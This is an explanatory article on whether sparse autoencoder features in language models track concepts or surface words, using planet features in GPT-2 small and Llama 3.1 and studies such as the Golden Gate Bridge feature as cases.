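# Do language model features track facts or words? The case of the planets

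## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to track planets

A feature is a unit of a language model's internal activity that researchers have isolated with a separate tool and can measure, strengthen or switch off. Most features have a short label, such as "planets in the solar system" or "Arabic script". The study of features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Large collections of labelled features are now public. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) plots 16,384 features from Google's Gemma Scope collection on a single map.

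Reading such a map as an inventory of the model's concepts means trusting its labels, which can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. A unit labelled "planets" might respond to planets, a string of letters, any text about space, or something the model has learned about planets. To find out which, one has to know how the tool builds the unit and where the label comes from.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

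A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word is often one token, while a single Arabic letter can take two. Developers train the model to predict the next token from the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that knowing the task tells us little about how a model performs it. The model could count which words tend to follow which, or it could form something like a concept.

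The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. At first this vector encodes only which token it is and where it stands in the text. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream; *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel between the model's components. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

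*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. So the token "Saturn" starts with the same vector in an astronomy textbook and in a used-car advertisement, and attention then adds information from the preceding words. Partway through the layers, the activations at "Saturn" contain both spelling and context, and a tool that splits them into parts could recover either.

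Neurons, the units built into the model's layers, were the obvious parts to study first. Each neuron produces one number at each token. Barez and colleagues describe a readable neuron for blue, which would be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing its value would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons are less specific. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

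The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several things is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one with a different combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps cause limited error because only a few of the things appear in any one passage. Bricken and colleagues give another reason that holds even without superposition. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers error, so it favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

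### The sparse autoencoder

If the meaningful parts are combinations of neurons, some method has to find the combinations. The best-known one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it approximates each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is an offset that is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is a direction, a list of as many numbers as x, scaled to length 1 and fixed after training. Each fᵢ is a strength, zero or positive, that changes from token to token. A feature is one such direction together with its strength. A planet feature would have zero strength at nearly every token of a cookery book and high strength at certain tokens of an astronomy book.

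The full set of directions is called the SAE's dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than x has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

A part called the encoder computes the strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

The encoder subtracts the offset from x. For each feature, it then weights the resulting numbers by that feature's row in the table Wₑ, sums them, and adds a constant from bₑ. The function ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, so a feature stays at zero unless the activation matches its row of weights closely enough.

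Training adjusts the offset, the directions, the weights and the thresholds so as to lower a single quantity, the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all active features, multiplied by a weight α that the researcher sets. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high α leaves few features active at once and loses information, while a low α gives a more faithful copy that is harder to interpret. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features. The SAEs trained in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, keep an average of 128 of 65,536 features active per input.

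The loss depends only on activations, directions and strengths, not on whether a feature corresponds to any object or category. A spelling that recurs in millions of passages can therefore help reconstruct activations as much as a concept can. Wang and colleagues criticize SAEs trained token by token on these grounds, arguing that the objective rewards wording and formatting along with meaning, and that all of them have to share the same small number of active features.

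A small calculation makes the point concrete. Suppose that the activation at "Saturn" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, one common to all planet names and one peculiar to Saturn. Two separate features would reproduce it at a penalty of 2α. One feature along the combined direction would reproduce it equally well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. If the dictionary has room, the loss is lower with a dedicated Saturn feature, even where the model itself relies on the direction that all planets share. (The general planet feature may then stay silent at "Saturn", an effect known as feature absorption.)

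Authors differ in how strictly they define "feature". Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the presence of some concept and causally affect its expression. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for the true concept and calls the SAE's unit a "latent". In the looser and very common usage, a feature is one unit of the dictionary, which may or may not correspond to a concept.

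### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces numbered, unnamed units, far too many for people to read through. OpenAI faced the same problem with neurons. Its 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 of those labels scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's own scale, but the great majority scored poorly.

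Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, build a version of this procedure for SAEs. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a short description. A scoring model then receives the description and a new set of excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature.

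There are several ways to score this last step. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, it classifies whole passages as active or inactive. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, averages the share of active passages and the share of inactive passages that the scorer classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

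The resulting label is a hypothesis about the feature, based on a small, biased sample. When Paulo and colleagues showed the labelling model only the passages with the strongest activation, it often wrote specific descriptions that didn't cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly from passages with strong and weak activation could produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

A unit's label can depend on the evidence used to choose it. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. One method used the tokens where the unit was active and labeled it a mix of locations, political words and code. Another method also used the output words that the unit makes more likely, and labeled it "cities". A second unit was labeled "citation numbers" until someone checked the token after each active one and found that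 it was always an 8.

A high score is weak evidence that a feature's label is correct. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took stored fuzzing scores from Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small and compared the language-model scorers with a rule that ignores the label and counts marked tokens. The scorers reached 0.838 and the rule 0.969. The rule works because the software marks more tokens in inactive passages than in active ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. The rule needs to know how many tokens are marked in the inactive passages, but a variant without that information still reached 0.905. These results cast doubt on the level of a score, but Chen did not find that the scores rank features in the wrong order. Scores also depend heavily on which passages are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random draw of passages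 accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores on one small model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 percent.

Planets are an especially difficult case for this procedure because passages that strongly activate a planet feature tend to contain the word "planet", two or three planet names and a good deal of astronomy. A labelling model given forty such passages cannot determine which of these the feature responds to.

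### Five things a "planets" feature might follow

The label fits at least five kinds of unit. One kind of word feature would respond to the spelling "planet", whatever it refers to, and another would respond to the spellings of the planets' names. A topic feature would respond to any text about astronomy. A concept feature would respond to mentions of planets, however the text words them, but not to other things with the same names. The fifth kind is a unit for a particular fact, such as the fact that astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006. The table gives one sentence for each kind and shows where an ideal unit would be active.

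| Sentence | Word "planet" | Planet names | Astronomy | Category of planets | Pluto fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cancelled her gym membership at Planet Fitness. | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The mechanic fitted new brakes to her old Saturn. | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The telescope picked up X-rays from a distant quasar. | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cassini spent thirteen years circling the ringed giant. | no | no | yes | yes | no |
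| The 2006 vote in Prague left the solar system with eight. | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the gym and car sentences, the clue comes before the ambiguous word because attention at a token draws only on that token and earlier ones. In "Her Saturn needs new brakes", the model reaches "Saturn" before anything has ruled out the planet, so a feature's response to the word would prove little. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. They distinguish between recognising the concept, which may require the surrounding sentence, and the concept of a financial institution itself, which should stay much the same from one text to another.

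Category and topic are harder to distinguish, since most sentences about planets are also about astronomy. Horoscopes help because they refer to planets without discussing astronomy in any real sense. For example, "The ruler of love enters Libra tonight" refers to Venus, so a concept feature should be active on it, but an astronomy feature need not be.

The fact differs in kind from the other four. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish having a concept from registering a contingent connection between concepts, and their example of such a connection is that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. A model could have adequate concepts of Pluto and of planets and still lack the connection that changed in 2006. A unit that is active on the Prague sentence might also be responding to "2006" or to "solar system". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations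 of Neurons*, distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses, and for a fact, use is what matters. A relevant test would be whether switching the unit off makes the model lose the year of Pluto's reclassification but keep the year of its discovery.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how closely a feature matches any one of these candidates. Precision is how often there is a planet when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when there is a planet. Suppose a book mentions planets 100 times, and a feature is active at 50 tokens, 45 of them among those mentions. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 0.9, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 0.45.

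As a planet detector, an astronomy feature has high recall but low precision, because it is also active on quasars. A feature for the name "Saturn" has high precision but low recall, since it gives few false alarms but misses most planets. The word feature for "planet" does poorly on both measures because it is active on gyms with "planet" in their names and misses planets described in other words, such as "the ringed giant". Beckmann and Queloz make the same argument about a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, but so would be a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, and we can only tell which it is by checking what else activates it.

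Bricken and colleagues measured precision and recall, which they called specificity and sensitivity, for a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the feature's precision was 81 percent. Precision ranged from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent where it was strongly active. Its recall was lower because it missed some cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

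Labels with good scores can still do badly on these measures. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the test items that fitted their labels, and only half of the items that activated them fitted. For SAE features, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a feature was active. Of 1,347 features with label scores of 0.9 or more, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor recall was therefore uncommon among well-labelled features, but the scores did not show which features had it. Human judges looked at new texts that had failed to activate such features and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals.

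Testing a feature's precision requires texts that nearly fit its label, because a "planets" feature's inactivity on recipes is little evidence that it responds only to planets. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes such a test, in which a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and others, close in meaning, that should not. For "planets", the second group might include texts about comets, moons and the car maker Saturn.

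### Three views

Beckmann and Queloz defend the view that features can stand for entities and concepts, with one unit linking the many ways of referring to the same thing. Sceptics think the features of ordinary token-by-token SAEs mostly follow words and other surface patterns, and Wang and colleagues supply some of the evidence for this. Others hold that a concept or fact is spread over many units, so no single feature contains all of a model's information about planets. The results of Bolik and colleagues lend support to this third view.

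## Planet features in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1

Neuronpedia gives every feature its own page, with a label, the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the share of tokens on which it is active, and the output words it promotes most. The planet features compared here come mainly from GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and Llama 3.1 8B, a thirty-two-layer model that Meta released in 2024. Both are weak by current standards, but researchers have published SAEs for all of their layers, so one can look for planet features at every stage of processing.

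*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) presents twelve dictionaries, each with 24,576 features, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1, trained at four positions in every layer, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. All the features below come from the residual stream.

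The list of raised words comes from the model's weights and involves no text. In its last step, a model compares the final residual stream with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more probable. The same comparison with a feature's direction d gives a score for each token t:

score(t) = uₜ · d

Here uₜ is the stored vector for t. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would raise most if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged. This calculation, called the logit lens, leaves out everything that later layers do in response to the feature.

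| Model and layer | Feature | Label (shortened) | Among the words raised most | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 975 | planets and planetary themes | planet, Planet, planets, planetary, Earth | 0.018% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 22828 | planets, the moon Titan, Pluto TV | Jupiter, Neptune, Pluto, Venus, Saturn, Ceres, Mercury | 0.007% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 16024 | mentions of planets | planets, orbiting, planet, planetary, asteroids | 0.009% |
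| GPT-2 small, 3 | 928 | planetary science | planetary, colonization, abduction, eclipse, outpost | 0.008% |
| GPT-2 small, 7 | 14642 | planets and the solar system | orbiting, orbits, Observatory | 0.073% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 9 | 4245 | solar system and celestial bodies | .gdx, panse, itself, Hammond | 0.043% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 30 | 20080 | astronomy and planet formation | planet, planets, rocky, planetary, transit | 0.046% |

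Each of these pages is based on a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. In a sample of that size, 0.018 percent is about 570 tokens, and 0.007 percent is about 220.

### Layer 0: a word feature by necessity

Bloom's SAEs take as input the residual stream before each layer. In a reply to a commenter, Bloom notes that layer 0 is therefore "just the embeddings", the starting vectors that encode a token and its position, so a feature's strength there can depend only on those two things.

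Feature 975 is a word feature, regardless of its label. In "She joined Planet Fitness" and "They discovered Planet Nine", the token " Planet" is third, so its layer 0 activation is identical in both sentences. The feature must therefore respond equally strongly to the gym and the planet. It also cannot detect a planet in "the ringed giant" unless it responds to every "giant" in the same position.

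The feature also promotes words related to "planet". According to Neuronpedia, its scores include 3.68 for " planet", 2.21 for " planets", 1.76 for " Earth", 1.73 for " continent" and 1.66 for " galaxy". GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score them for output, so at layer 0 the highest-scoring tokens are roughly those whose own vectors point in the feature's direction. Training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so the table already contains some of what we would call meaning. But the vector for "galaxy" is the same in an astronomy paper and in "a galaxy of film stars", so the feature could have this list of related words even if it didn't respond to context at all.

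### Layer 1: planets, bodies in the solar system or Roman gods

By layer 1, the model has applied attention once, which can bring in information from earlier words, so a feature could in principle distinguish Saturn the planet from Saturn the car. Neuronpedia shows two labels for feature 22828. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label covers Jupiter, Saturn, the moon Titan and "a company named Pluto TV", while GPT-4o mini's mentions only planets and moons.

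The label includes Pluto TV, a streaming service, which suggests that the feature responds to the name "Pluto" regardless of what it refers to. This evidence is limited because "TV" comes after "Pluto", so the model may have had no sign that the text was about television when it processed "Pluto". A passage that began "The streaming service Pluto" would be a much better test.

Pluto and Ceres are dwarf planets and Titan is a moon, so if the feature follows a category, the category is wider than the eight planets. It could be "bodies in the solar system" or "Roman gods", since Jupiter, Neptune, Pluto, Venus, Saturn, Ceres and Mercury are all named after Roman gods. Earth's English name does not come from a Roman god, and Earth is missing from the top ten, which fits the second reading. Mars is also missing, which fits neither reading. Both absences are weak evidence, since a word ranked eleventh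 would not appear in the list.

Listing more of the words a feature raises would not show which of these readings is right, because a model's output vocabulary consists of spellings. The token " Mercury" is the same for the planet, the god, the car brand and the singer of Queen, so a feature for the planet and a feature for the name would both raise it.

Labels can't settle the question either. They are based on passages that strongly activate a feature, which Bloom warns "can be very misleading", and he suggests finding misleading cases as a research project. He and his colleagues express a similar reservation about their own check of Llama features, in which GPT-4o saw the twenty passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-4o found no discernible pattern for about a tenth of the features, and the check didn't cover weaker activations.

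Two labels for the same feature can also conflict. For feature 4958 at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia has one label about "Saturn and Uranium" and another about "Saturn and Uranus". The token " Uran" may explain the difference, since it can begin either word. At that token, the model could distinguish the planet from the metal only by using the preceding text.

Layer 1 has a second planet feature, 16024. Neuronpedia lists "planets", "orbiting" and "planet" among the words it makes more likely, whereas feature 22828 makes names more likely. One would expect word features to separate the common noun from the names in this way. The model could still have a shared planet direction, because an SAE's training can favour specific features over a general one, as the Saturn calculation above showed.

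### Later layers of GPT-2 small

Feature 16024 seems to have close relatives in later layers. Neuronpedia shows that feature 7265 at layer 3 raises "orbiting" and "Venus", as feature 16024 does, and also raises the fragment "ouched", which has no obvious link to planets. Both features lower "DOS", "DEP" and "Reviewer". Feature 3476 at layer 8 also raises "orbiting", "Venus" and "ouched" and lowers "DOS". Bloom trained a separate SAE for each layer, so these shared oddities suggest that all three SAEs found much the same direction in the model, and a direction that persists from layer 1 to layer 8 is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's training. What the direction responds to could still change between layers, and its firing rate rises from 0.009 percent of tokens at layers 1 and 3 to 0.036 percent at layer 8.

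Feature 928 at layer 3 is less clearly about planets. Neuronpedia labels it as being about planetary science, but "colonization", "abduction", "outpost" and "warfare" belong more to science fiction. All four would make sense after an adjective such as "alien" or "interplanetary", so the feature may respond to such adjectives. The text that activates a feature can differ from the text it makes the model write next.

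At layer 7, the list for feature 14642 on Neuronpedia contains "orbiting", "orbits" and "Observatory", and the endings "arium", "oid" and "oids". The full words relate to astronomy in general. The endings would complete words such as "planetarium" and "planetoid", so the feature also relates to how the model might finish a word that begins with "planet". This is slight evidence that the feature tracks spelling, but a concept feature could also have these endings on its list, because the model has to spell whatever it writes about.

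This feature is active about ten times as often as feature 22828 at layer 1, on the same kind of text. Part of the difference comes from the SAEs. Bloom reports an average of 15 active features per token at layer 1 and 57 at layer 7, which is only a fourfold increase. The rest would make sense if this were a topic feature, active throughout a passage on astronomy, or a concept feature that stays active on the words after a planet's name because attention has carried the information forward.

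### Llama 3.1 8B

Neuronpedia labels feature 4245 at layer 9 of Llama as being about the solar system, but the words it raises most have nothing to do with space. They include ".gdx", "panse", "itself" and "Hammond", while " Rocket" is among the words it lowers most. The highest score is 0.15 and the lowest is −0.20, so the raised words barely stand out. Neuronpedia shows the same pattern in other early features. One at layer 3, whose label refers to planets and their attributes, raises "Sharper", "Wrath" and "Cheat". One at layer 7, with a label about exoplanets (planets of other stars), raises fragments such as "icz" and "oggles".

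The token lists become readable near the end of the model. Neuronpedia shows feature 20080 at layer 30 raising "planet" with a score of 0.36, followed by "planets", "rocky", "transit", and " ex" and " habit", which probably begin "exoplanet" and "habitable". Only one layer follows layer 30, compared with 22 after layer 9. The layer 9 and layer 30 features are active on almost the same share of tokens, so firing rate can't explain why only the later list is readable. Their similar rates alone don't make them the same feature at two depths, since they come from separate dictionaries.

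The logit lens is the likelier explanation. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, measured how much it misses. They strengthened features of GPT-2 small while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most. On average, the logit lens's list of 25 tokens contained 12.6 percent of them, or about three. It contained 11.7 percent of the tokens on which the features were most active. On two Gemma models and one Qwen model, it contained only 6 to 8 percent of the tokens that rose most.

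Lee and colleagues then included the effects that pass through later layers. In one of their examples from GPT-2 small, the list changed from fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate" to "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". The average match improved only to 15.2 percent, so even the improved lists are a poor guide to what a feature does. For Llama's layer 9 feature, ".gdx" and "Hammond" therefore neither support the solar-system label nor give a reason to reject it.

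Early features in GPT-2 small probably have more readable lists because the model uses the same table of token vectors for input and output. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate tables, so a direction close to a word's input vector may not be close to its output vector.

The larger Llama dictionaries contain rarer features. In a large dictionary, He and colleagues found a feature for Brexit whose closest match in the smaller ones was a feature for historical movements in general. Planet features may split in the same way. According to Neuronpedia, a feature at layer 17 with a label about "planetary designations" is active on 0.001 percent of tokens. That is around thirty tokens in 3.1 million, which is very little evidence for a label.

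### A test for planet features

Testing a feature on chosen sentences avoids these problems. The sentences should distinguish between candidate explanations that ordinary text does not separate. Neuronpedia lets visitors run their own sentences through a model and see where a feature is active, without programming. Published tests on ambiguous words take a similar approach.

"The sixth planet from the Sun" refers to Saturn without naming it, so it can be used to test a feature like 22828, which seems to follow names. For a feature like 975, the description also has to avoid the word "planet", as "the ringed giant" does. The test should measure activity at the end of the description or after it, because "the sixth planet from the" could still continue in another way.

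Planet names used for other things, such as mercury the metal, Mars the god and a Saturn car, are suitable test cases. The clue again comes before the name, as in "The legions sacrificed a bull to Mars". GPT-2 has different tokens for " Mercury" and " mercury", so a feature that ignores the metal in lower case may only be missing the token it responds to. "Chemistry Lesson Four: Mercury" avoids this problem because the metal is capitalized. For the common noun "planet", suitable cases include businesses such as Planet Fitness and Planet Hollywood.

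Near misses such as Pluto, Titan and exoplanets help show how broad a feature's category is. A feature active on all three may track worlds of any kind, while one active on Pluto and Titan but not on exoplanets may track the solar system. Whether Pluto is a planet depends on the definition, so it is better to report these cases separately than to score them as right or wrong. A feature may also be inactive on exoplanets because the dictionary has a separate feature for them.

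Chinese "土星" is a better test than French "Saturne" of whether a feature tracks the planet or the word, because "Saturne" shares most of its letters with the English name and "土星" shares none. A list of the words that a feature raises, or makes the model more likely to output, can't replace this test, as a feature in Google's Gemma 2B shows. Its label on Neuronpedia is about the planet Mars, and it raises "Mars", "MARS", "mars" and the Spanish "Marte", as a feature for the planet in any language might. But it also raises "stockholm", and it is active on 0.177 percent of tokens, or one in 565. Mars can hardly come up that often in ordinary web text, so most of what activates the feature is probably something else. A feature at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B is also ambiguous. Neuronpedia lists "planet" and "worlds" among its raised words, but also " PLAN" and the Russian "план", which could be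 the beginnings of "PLANET" and "планета" or just the word "plan". Testing the feature on a few sentences about plans would help to decide.

If a model splits "Uranus" into " Uran" and "us", a feature that is active at the last token should count as active on the name. The same applies to "Jupiter" without a space before it. The fragment "upiter" is among the tokens that feature 22828 makes more likely, so that feature may not distinguish the whole name from the split one.

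### The arithmetic

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how an ideal feature of each type would respond to 100 sentences, 25 of each of four kinds. A feature counts as active on a sentence if it responds at the relevant words.

| Kind of sentence (25 of each) | Word feature (names) | Topic feature | Concept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets named | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Planets described without a name | 0 | 25 | 25 |
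| The same names used for other things | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Astronomy without planets | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| All active sentences | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Active sentences about planets | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Fifty of the sentences are about planets. The word feature is active on 50 sentences, 25 of which are about planets, so its precision and recall are both 50 percent. The topic feature is active on all 50 planet sentences and on 25 others about quasars and similar objects, so its precision is 67 percent and its recall is 100 percent. A feature that was active on every sentence would have a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent.

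Precision depends on the mix of sentences. With only 5 sentences about cars, gods and metals instead of 25, the word feature would be right in 25 of 30 cases, raising its precision to 83 percent. In an astronomy magazine, which rarely mentions Saturn cars, its precision could come close to 100 percent. Measuring precision on ordinary text can therefore make a word feature look like a concept feature.

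Features that respond to different kinds of sentences can also get the same two percentages. A feature active on all the sentences that describe a planet without naming it and all the astronomy sentences that don't involve planets, but on none that contain a planet's name, would score 50 and 50, just like the word feature. This could happen if more specific features for Saturn, Mars and so on were active on the names in place of a general topic feature. The counts for each kind of sentence distinguish the two cases.

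Real features will seldom be so tidy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one is active on all 25 named planets, 15 of the 25 described ones, 5 of the other uses and 5 of the astronomy sentences. It responds to every name but misses two descriptions in five. Its precision and recall are both 80 percent, so from those scores alone it would look like a slightly noisy concept feature. With only 25 descriptions, the true rate at which it responds to them could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent, so measuring how far it depends on names would require more descriptions.

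## The view that features stand for entities and concepts

The case for this view rests on features that respond to one thing in many forms. For example, a feature might be active on "Saturn" in an English sentence, on "土星" in a Chinese one, on "the ringed giant" and on a photograph of the planet, and strengthening it might make the model write about Saturn. A defender of the view would say that the feature stands for the planet, because the planet is the only thing these inputs share. Defenders accept that a model also needs word features for reading and spelling, but they hold that other features, mostly in the middle layers, track things and categories. The best evidence so far comes from studies of features for subjects other than planets, including a bridge, the opposite of "small", capital cities and spiders.

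### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. They used activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest dictionary contained a feature whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

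To check the feature's precision, they drew about 1,000 of its activations from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model from the same family, rated how well each text matched the description. It rated texts with strong activation as highly consistent with the description, and texts with weaker activation as less consistent. The feature is therefore unlikely to stand for bridges or landmarks in general. It could still stand for the name, because English texts about the bridge usually name it. All five excerpts the paper prints for this feature contain the words "Golden Gate".

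Translations are a better test of whether the feature responds to the name. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every case, the Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The Greek sentence spells the English name in Greek letters and the Russian one translates it, so the two names don't look or sound alike, and a feature for the English spelling would not activate on either.

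The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Some features respond to almost any picture, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate feature ranked first among those that remained, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. A sceptic could reply that the feature tracks the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", which the model is likely to write after seeing a picture of the bridge. The feature would still link a picture, a Russian phrase and an English one, which is much of what defenders mean by a concept.

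Recall is less certain. Templeton and colleagues write that they had trouble measuring it, and they call the Wikipedia test a basic check. Each sentence in that test names the bridge in some language. Neither the translations nor the ratings show whether the feature responds to an English description that avoids the name, such as "the red suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay".

At the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the entity feature for the bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. So the model's activation at this token represents the entity, the words and the category together, and an SAE can give each a separate feature. The same could be true of "Saturn", in which case finding a word feature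 for the planet wouldn't be evidence against a concept feature.

In the steering experiment, the researchers held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its highest natural strength during a conversation, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result is a separate check on the feature's label, because the researchers had worked out the label from texts that activate the feature and then steered where it was inactive. It is weaker evidence on whether the feature stands for the bridge or its name, since strengthening a feature for the name would presumably also make Claude bring up the bridge. The experiment also used a strength that the feature never reaches in ordinary use.

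A less famous feature from the same paper, which responds to computer functions that add numbers, separates meaning from spelling more clearly. When a program defines a function called "bar" to perform addition, the feature is active on "bar", but when the program defines "bar" to multiply, it isn't. It is also active if "bar" calls another function that does the adding. The name is the same each time and has nothing to do with addition, so the difference must come from what the function does. Forcing the feature on in code that doesn't add made the model respond as if the code added numbers.

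### Which entities get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept has a feature, they looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They gave the model a short prompt naming each example, took the five most active features at the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet label them. A human rater then judged whether any label specifically identified the example. The standard was fairly lenient. A feature labeled as being about mid-century physicists would count as a Richard Feynman feature only if the label added something like "especially Richard Feynman".

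Things that the training text mentioned often nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. Larger dictionaries reached rarer things. The researchers found a simple rule for the frequency at which a thing has an even chance of its own feature:

frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million active, or live, features, so a thing had to come up about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often, to have a feature. Representing something that comes up once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

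If the rule carried over to the GPT-2 small dictionaries, which have 24,576 features each, an entity would need to appear about once in 25,000 tokens to get its own feature. Feature 22828, the layer 1 feature that raises planet names, is active on about one token in 14,000, and several names share those activations, so most of them must appear less often than that threshold. The rule comes from a much larger model and may not hold for GPT-2, but it could explain why the feature groups the planets together, since the dictionary would be too small to separate them. A dictionary with millions of features would probably have one for each planet.

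The rule does not specify whether such a feature would track the planet or its name. Templeton and colleagues deliberately chose things with a single unambiguous name, which excludes Mercury and Saturn.

### The same features in three languages

A year later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence in English, French or Chinese with the opposite of "small".

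The three runs had a similar structure. Early features represented the language of the prompt. Other features represented smallness and the request for an opposite, and these activated features for largeness. The language features then helped select "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the features that mattered most to the answer in all three.

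Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of this process at a time:

- They suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
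- They replaced the features for the prompt's language with those for another, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

Features taken from English text also worked in French and Chinese, which would be strange if they followed English spellings. However, the synonym swap changed the answer only once the new features reached about four times their normal strength, and the researchers set them to six times.

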